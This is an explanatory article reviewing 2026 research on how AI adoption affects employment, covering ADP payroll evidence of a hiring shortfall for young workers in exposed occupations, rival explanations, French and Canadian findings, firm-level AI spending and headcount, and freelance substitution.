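Payroll records don't depend on employers' stated reasons for layoffs, because they show only who is employed. The most detailed study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses anonymous records from ADP, which runs payroll for other firms. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that appear in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026.

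They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much a language model could help with the job's tasks, with software developers and customer service staff ranking high. They divided the occupations into five groups and compared employment in each with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of mass displacement overall. Employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% between 2022 and 2026 in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The researchers report this as a 19% shortfall, meaning that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

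The shortfall is large for this age group but small relative to total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them were in jobs exposed to AI in 2022. If those jobs had grown by 10% instead of shrinking by 11%, total employment would have been at most 1.2% higher. Executives who say AI hasn't changed their headcount could easily miss an effect of that size.

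The gap in young workers' employment between the jobs most and least exposed to AI came from slower hiring rather than dismissals, as Oi's theory of hiring costs would predict. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. The drop in hiring also explains how the shortfall can be so much larger than layoff counts suggest, because a company can stop recruiting graduates without announcing any cuts.

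Brynjolfsson and colleagues also drew on data about how people use Anthropic's Claude, which separates requests that hand a task over to the model from requests where the person works with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but did not fall in the same way where they mostly work with the model. In a statistical comparison that included both kinds of use, only handing tasks over was associated with significantly lower employment for young people.

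### Interest rates, overhiring and education

AI does not easily explain the first part of the decline, because firms were hardly using language models in early 2023. US interest rates also rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic boom. According to Fortune (2026), critics objected to the study as soon as its first version appeared in August 2025.

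Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of the rival explanations by comparing otherwise similar occupations at firms with records back to 2018. The table shows how far employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
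| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap, which kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. Overhiring is a weaker explanation than it looks, because the gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. By November 2022, exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other jobs, so the later decline wasn't simply the end of a boom.

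Education is the most serious problem, because adjusting for it halves the gap. With all three adjustments, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gap of about 19 points to an advantage of about 3, so the true gap could be zero. Employers may have cut back on graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, which would have hurt exposed jobs because they employ so many graduates. But AI is good at the knowledge people learn from textbooks, so falling demand for graduates may be how AI affects employment. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. They found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which is some evidence against the first explanation.

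A general hiring slowdown is another possible explanation. If every firm hires less, people looking for their first job suffer most, and jobs exposed to AI hire more of their workers straight from college. The researchers reply that firms cut hiring of young workers in exposed jobs by more than a general slowdown would explain.

The 19% employment gap for young workers should be treated with caution because it is a simple comparison without any adjustment. Earlier versions of the study adjusted for changes in each firm's overall hiring and found gaps of 13% and then 16%. Those estimates still point the same way, but improvements to the data have made them more sensitive to the method. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) states that the 19% is unadjusted and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.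 It does not present the figure as a measure of AI's effect. AI probably explains some of the gap, since interest rates alone would not produce its age pattern or its link to automation, but its effect could be much smaller than 19%.

Other American data partly support these findings. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms and counted firms as adopters if they advertised jobs for people to integrate generative AI. They too found that fewer people entered junior roles. Comparing firms instead of occupations tests the mechanism more directly, although a firm that advertises for AI specialists may differ from its competitors in other ways. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention one study that suggests there were also layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs in California.

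### France and Canada

The Banque de France reported a similar result in October 2026 in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, while total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Permanent contracts are the hardest to end, so employers unsure whether a job will last would probably cut back on them first. Comparing occupations rules out anything that hurts all young workers equally, but not a shock that hit office jobs harder. European interest rates were also rising in late 2022, so the timing is no more conclusive in France than in the United States.

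A Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, Head Topics reported in November 2026. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a common cause such as a weak economy. In the ADP data, by contrast, young people's employment in the less exposed jobs grew by 10%. Both results could be right, since the two labor markets may differ. But the Canadian result shows why exposed jobs need to be compared with less exposed ones, since otherwise AI would have been blamed for a decline that was happening in both.

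### From AI spending to later headcount

Exposure scores describe occupations, so two insurers with identical staff get the same score even if one spends heavily on AI and the other buys none. A better test would track each firm's spending on AI and later changes in its headcount.

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matches firms' AI payments through Ramp with Revelio Labs' data from online professional profiles. The matched data cover 21,559 US firms from January 2021 to February 2026.

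A firm counts as an adopter if it spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months, a rule that excludes one-off experiments. Adoption dates from the first month of the first such run. The researchers divided each firm's AI spending in those three months by its headcount just before adoption. The top third of adopters, the high spenders, averaged $33.67 per employee per month, compared with $2.78 for the other two thirds.

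Firms that adopted AI were already growing faster than firms that never did, so comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading. Kharazian and colleagues instead compared early adopters with later ones. For example, they would compare a firm that started paying for AI in March 2024 with a similar firm that started in March 2025, over the year between those dates. They compared high spenders only with future high spenders and adjusted for sector.

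| Outcome, average over the two years after adoption | Low spenders | High spenders |
|---|---|---|
| Total headcount | −0.6% (not significant) | +10.2% |
| Entry-level headcount | −1.7% (not significant) | +12.0% |
| Customer service headcount | −2.0% (not significant) | +6.3% |

Hiring at firms that spent heavily on AI appears to contradict the idea that AI spending replaces salaries. These firms hired more people, including juniors and customer service staff, whose work AI agents would be expected to take over first. The gain grew from about 2% after three months to about 32% after eighteen.

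The 10.2% increase in headcount among high spenders may be too large for AI spending to have caused. The average high spender had 27 employees and paid about $900 a month for AI, or less than $11,000 a year. The increase amounts to 2.7 extra people, who would cost about $340,000 a year at the group's average salary. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) also questions whether such low spending could have caused so much hiring.

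Venture capital may explain why firms that adopted AI grew faster. About a third of adopters had venture backing, compared with a tenth of the firms that never adopted. A start-up that raises $10 million in March may buy AI subscriptions that month and spend the next year hiring. A similar start-up that raises its money a year later will look like a slower-growing firm without AI. Comparing trends before adoption can't detect this, because the money arrives all at once. That comparison did show other differences, with the high spenders' headcount differing measurably from the comparison group's in three of the eleven earlier months checked.

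The gain was statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software and media. For finance and insurance, the estimate for high spenders was slightly negative and very uncertain.

The AI spending in the study is also modest. At $33.67 a month per employee, a firm is buying each one roughly a chat subscription, while Uber's engineers could spend up to $3,000 a month on two coding tools. Ramp reported on November 30 that people still direct and supervise most of the AI use its customers pay for, so agents that replace whole jobs would be rare in such data. A firm that used AI to cut outsourced customer service, as Klarna did, would also show no job losses.

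Kharazian and colleagues conclude that readers should be sceptical when chief executives blame layoffs on AI, but their data support only the narrower conclusion that small firms which paid for AI early did not shrink as a result. Fast-growing start-ups can add staff while a large company such as Block cuts 4,000 jobs. By contrast, in the Danish payroll study, which did not depend on online profiles, firms that adopted AI in 2023 fell 11% behind trend.

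The evidence on very large companies is thinner. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) sorted the largest listed US companies by level of AI adoption and compared their headcounts from 2016 to 2025. Outside technology, average headcount was about the same at every level. Among technology companies, the most advanced adopters employed far more people, probably because the biggest technology companies were also the first to build AI. There was no large contraction, but comparing company sizes can't show how adoption affected headcount at any of them.

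### Freelancers

The clearest sign that firms are spending on AI instead of people comes from freelance work. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used Ramp's payment data to compare firms that had relied heavily on online freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT with firms that had not. The heavy users later adopted AI more intensively and cut their freelance spending. For every dollar they cut, they spent about three cents more on AI.

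Spending three cents on AI for each dollar cut from freelancers would be a large saving if the AI did all the same work, but firms may also have dropped some of the work, given it to their own staff or hired the freelancers directly. Replacing freelancers was also a minor use of AI. According to beSpacific's *Payrolls to Prompts*, marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66% of the firms' spending in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while AI model suppliers rose from zero to 2.85%. The rise was more than five times the fall, so most of the money for AI must have come from somewhere else.

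A fall in freelance spending may be a poor guide to how fast firms will cut salaried jobs, because a firm pays almost no separation cost when it stops using a freelancer. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cautions that online freelance marketplaces are a small part of the labor market and consist mostly of short contracts with individuals.
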